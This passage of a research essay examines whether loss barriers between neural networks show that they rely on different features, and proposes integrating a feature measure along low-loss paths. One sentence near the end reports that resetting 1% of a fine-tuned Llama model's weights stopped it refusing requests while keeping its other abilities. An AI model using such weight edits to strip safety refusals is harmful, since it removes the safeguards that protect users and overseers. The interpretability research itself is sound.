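| CBFT | 73.2 / 38.5 | 69.2 / 66.7 | 72.3 / 34.7 | 8.6 / 21.2 |
| CBFT without the barrier term | 75.9 / 40.2 | 90.0 / 99.9 | 72.1 / 13.7 | 18.6 / 88.9 |
| CBFT without the invariance term | 72.9 / 35.7 | 65.2 / 64.2 | 71.3 / 26.0 | 8.3 / 25.5 |

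After ordinary fine-tuning, the networks still mostly followed the cue. CBFT almost eliminated this on CIFAR-10 and reduced it on CIFAR-100. The barrier term was essential on CIFAR-100, because without it the network behaved almost as it did after ordinary fine-tuning.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that creating a barrier changes the features a network uses, because the barrier term also acts on the new network directly. At t = 0, the point on the line is the new network itself, and the term affects the weights most there because its gradient is multiplied by 1 − t. The term therefore penalises the new network for doing too well on images with the cue, which would discourage reliance on the cue whatever happened in the middle of the line. Applying the penalty only near the middle would be a better test.

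Creating a barrier also doesn't determine which feature replaces the old one. On the dataset with clothing pictures, the network trained without the invariance term reached 74.6% accuracy with no cue but only 28.2% with a correct cue, because it had learned to avoid the answer the cue pointed to.

### What a barrier implies

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks must rely on different features if a barrier remains between them after accounting for the symmetries of their architecture. This condition is needed because even networks that compute the same function can have a barrier between them, as in the uv example.

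For the same reason, different features could not have caused the barriers that Theus and colleagues removed by rotating transformers' weights. Juneja and colleagues tried to match the units within BERT's attention heads, and the best match left every unit in place. They didn't test rotations, although large rotations seem unlikely between models that started from the same pretrained weights.

No complete list of symmetries exists for new networks, so a barrier that remains after matching may only mean that the search missed a better match. Such a barrier is a reason to test whether the networks use different features, but it doesn't prove that they do.

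The proof in Lubana and colleagues' paper supports the converse of their conjecture. It uses a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units whose outputs are averaged. For any one image, each unit's output along the straight line between two networks either changes linearly or bends upwards where the unit switches on or off. If the average stays constant, no unit's output can bend, so each unit must be on at both ends or off at both ends. Lubana and colleagues argue that networks relying on cues of different complexity would switch their units on for different images, so there must be a barrier between them. It follows that the absence of a barrier rules out such a difference, but the presence of a barrier doesn't show that the networks rely on different cues.

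Other descriptions of this research also mix the two directions of the implication. An earlier abstract by the same group, *A Mechanistic Lens on Mode Connectivity*, states that linearly connected networks are mechanistically similar. A forum post, *speculative inferences about path dependence in llm*, attributes the same claim to the full paper. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025), which derives new theoretical cases where linear connectivity fails, instead cites the paper as showing that a barrier indicates reliance on different attributes.

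### Different features without a barrier

Two networks can use different features even when there is no loss barrier between them, as in a simple example that Lubana and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a network's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in the training data both cues, x₁ and x₂, always equal the correct answer. A network with weights (1, 0) uses only the first cue, and one with weights (0, 1) uses only the second. Every point on the straight line between them, such as (½, ½), also gives the correct output, so the loss is zero along the whole line.

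Lubana and colleagues consider such cases mainly theoretical, because gradient descent tends to use all equally simple cues at once. But their experiments compare a very easy cue with much harder ones, so they don't cover cues of similar difficulty, which may be common in real data.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) includes evidence that Yunis and colleagues first published in 2022. They found sets of trained networks in which every weighted average of the networks had a low loss, including averages of more than two. Each network was accurate, but the whole set shared only a small number of correct predictions. This shows that linearly connected networks can behave differently on particular examples, but it's weaker evidence that they use different features. If ten networks were each 90% accurate and made independent errors, all ten would be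 right on only 35% of examples, even if they had learned similar rules.

A barrier can also be absent because of shared early training, matched units or greater width. Differences in barriers are not much evidence about features unless these factors are equal across the networks being compared.

Transformers trained on ambiguous data would allow a better test. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), transformers with three to six layers learned to turn statements into questions, with 80 random seeds for each setting. The training questions fitted two rules. For "The dog that can swim will bark", one rule moves the first auxiliary verb, "can", and the other moves the main one, "will". Performance on sentences that separate the rules was bimodal, so the same training could produce networks that prefer different rules. Researchers could match these networks' symmetries, measure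 the barriers between them, and check whether the barriers are lower between networks that prefer the same rule.

### Why a low-loss path can't locate a feature

The evidence is much clearer for curved paths, which can join networks whether or not they share features. Lubana and colleagues point out that, under some mathematical conditions, a single spare unit in each layer guarantees a zero-loss path between any two perfect solutions. Juneja and colleagues found curves between BERT models from different groups along which the ordinary loss stayed nearly constant while the loss on the misleading sentence pairs rose to a peak.

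*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) joined independently trained networks that had learned addition modulo 97, a task for which the mechanism is well understood. The loss stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy above 99.85% along the whole path, and ten repetitions gave similar results. Such networks can use different frequencies, so some of these paths may join different versions of the mechanism.

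Integrating the ordinary loss along such a path can't show where the change took place, because the search finds paths along which this loss hardly changes. In the two-cue network, every slope is zero along the line, so both weights get zero credit even though the network switches completely from one cue to the other.

### Integrating a measure of the feature

A natural alternative is to keep the low-loss path but integrate a quantity that does change along it. This could be the loss on images with a random cue, or the difference between the scores for two answers when the cue points to one and the object to the other. If q is this quantity and the path runs from network A at t = 0 to network B at t = 1, the credit of weight i is

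Cᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂q/∂θᵢ)(dθᵢ/dt) dt

The credits add up to q(B) − q(A), which is large if the networks rely on different cues. Holding the ordinary loss low keeps the path among working networks, so the credits describe a change of cue instead of damage and repair. The search for the path should use data on which both networks do well and exclude the altered examples.

In the two-cue network, when the cues disagree (x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1), the output q falls from 1 to −1 as the weights move along the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and each weight gets a credit of −1. If the second cue is removed instead (x₂ = 0), q falls from 1 to 0 and the first weight gets all the credit. The result depends on how researchers alter the example, so they would need to try several alterations.

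No published study appears to have computed credits in this way, though the parts of the method exist separately. *Restoring without Forgetting* writes the integral for any path between two networks, then chooses the straight line. Arora and colleagues use a learned mask, instead of a path integral, to trace behaviour to weight differences. Resetting 1% of the weights in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to their values before fine-tuning stopped the model refusing requests but preserved its other abilities. This shows that a small set of weight differences can control a behaviour, and the proposed credits can be compared with this method.

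The credits would still depend on the route, so a weight that ranked highly on only one of several low-loss paths would be a poor candidate. Two networks also differ in many ways unrelated to the cue, and weights that only rearrange the same information could get large credits that cancel. Computing credits between two networks that rely on the same cue would show the size of this effect. Juneja and colleagues found a peak in the loss on misleading sentences, so gains and losses in different sections of the path could also cancel. Recording credits for each section as well would show these changes separately.

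Lubana and colleagues' fine-tuned networks would be a good place to start, because the cue is known and the old and new networks are closely related. Researchers could rank the weights by credit, change the top 1% from their values in the old network to their values in the new one, and test the modified network on all four kinds of image. As controls, they could do the same with an equal number of random weights, and with the weights that differ most between the networks. If the credited weights are responsible for the change of cue, changing them should alter how the network responds to a random box but leave its accuracy on photographs without boxes nearly unchanged.

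Modular addition would allow a stricter test. For two networks that use different frequencies, q could be the strength of one frequency in the outputs. Researchers can already identify the units that carry each frequency, so they could check whether the credited weights belong to those units.
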